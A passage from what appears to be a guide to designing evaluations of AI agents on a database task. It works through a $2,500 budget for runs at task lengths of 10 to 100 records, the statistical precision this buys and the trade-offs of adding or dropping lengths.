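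Successive halving on a grid can also eliminate the wrong agent. If the first round uses only short tasks because they are cheap, it may drop an agent that would have been best at 100 records, so every round should include all the lengths that matter. Agents eliminated early will have too few runs for a useful curve, so the method is better for choosing an agent than for measuring the effect of length.

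### A grid for $2,500

Suppose an evaluator has $2,500 for model charges and wants to compare two agents on the database task. Each record takes three actions, and each action adds 500 tokens. At the cached prices used above, and excluding output tokens, a run costs about $0.20 at ten records, $0.90 at 25, $3.20 at 50 and $12 at 100. The example grid, with nine databases at each length and three runs on each database, would cost $880 for both agents.

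New databases cost almost nothing, so the evaluator uses 40 of them instead of nine, with prefix-comparable tasks at the four lengths. Both agents attempt every database once at every length and ten randomly chosen databases a second time, which gives each agent 50 runs at each length.

| Target length | Runs for both agents | Cost per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | $0.20 | $20 |
| 25 | 100 | $0.90 | $90 |
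| 50 | 100 | $3.20 | $320 |
| 100 | 100 | $12.00 | $1,200 |
| All lengths | 400 | | $1,630 |

Most of the remaining $870 may be needed for stuck runs and a pilot. With a limit of five actions per record, an agent that gets stuck at 100 records can make 500 actions instead of 300, which raises the cost of its run to about $32. If a fifth of all runs reach their limits, the total rises by about $550. A pilot of nine runs per agent at 100 records costs another $216. That leaves about $100 for repeating runs that fail because of infrastructure problems. The model needs a context window of at least 250,000 tokens so that the scaffold never has to summarise.

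With the variances estimated earlier for 50 records, the standard error of one agent's success rate is 7.9 points, down from 13.6 in the example grid. If the same variances apply at 100 records and the agents' success rates across databases have a correlation of 0.8, the grid can reliably detect a gap of about 25 points between them. At that length, an agent that gets 99.5% of records right should beat one that gets 99.0% right by 24 points, so the grid is just about large enough to detect the difference. The second runs make the averages only slightly more precise, but they provide 80 pairs of runs for estimating how consistent the agents are.

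The evaluator also tests the prefix assumption, using copies of the database saved at record 50 of the 100-record runs. For one agent, this test can reliably detect a difference of about 23 points, which is smaller than the largest effect Zhao found but larger than the other effects. Detecting a ten-point difference would take about 230 databases, with one run at each of the two lengths, and would cost $3,500 per agent.

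Leaving out the three shorter lengths would save $430 but make this test impossible. Adding a cell at 200 records would cost about $46 per run, or $4,600 for both agents, nearly three times as much as the other four cells together. If the pilot shows that both agents still succeed most of the time at 100 records, the evaluator could drop the 100-record cell and use the money for 15 runs per agent at 200 records, but the estimate at the longest length would then be much less precise.
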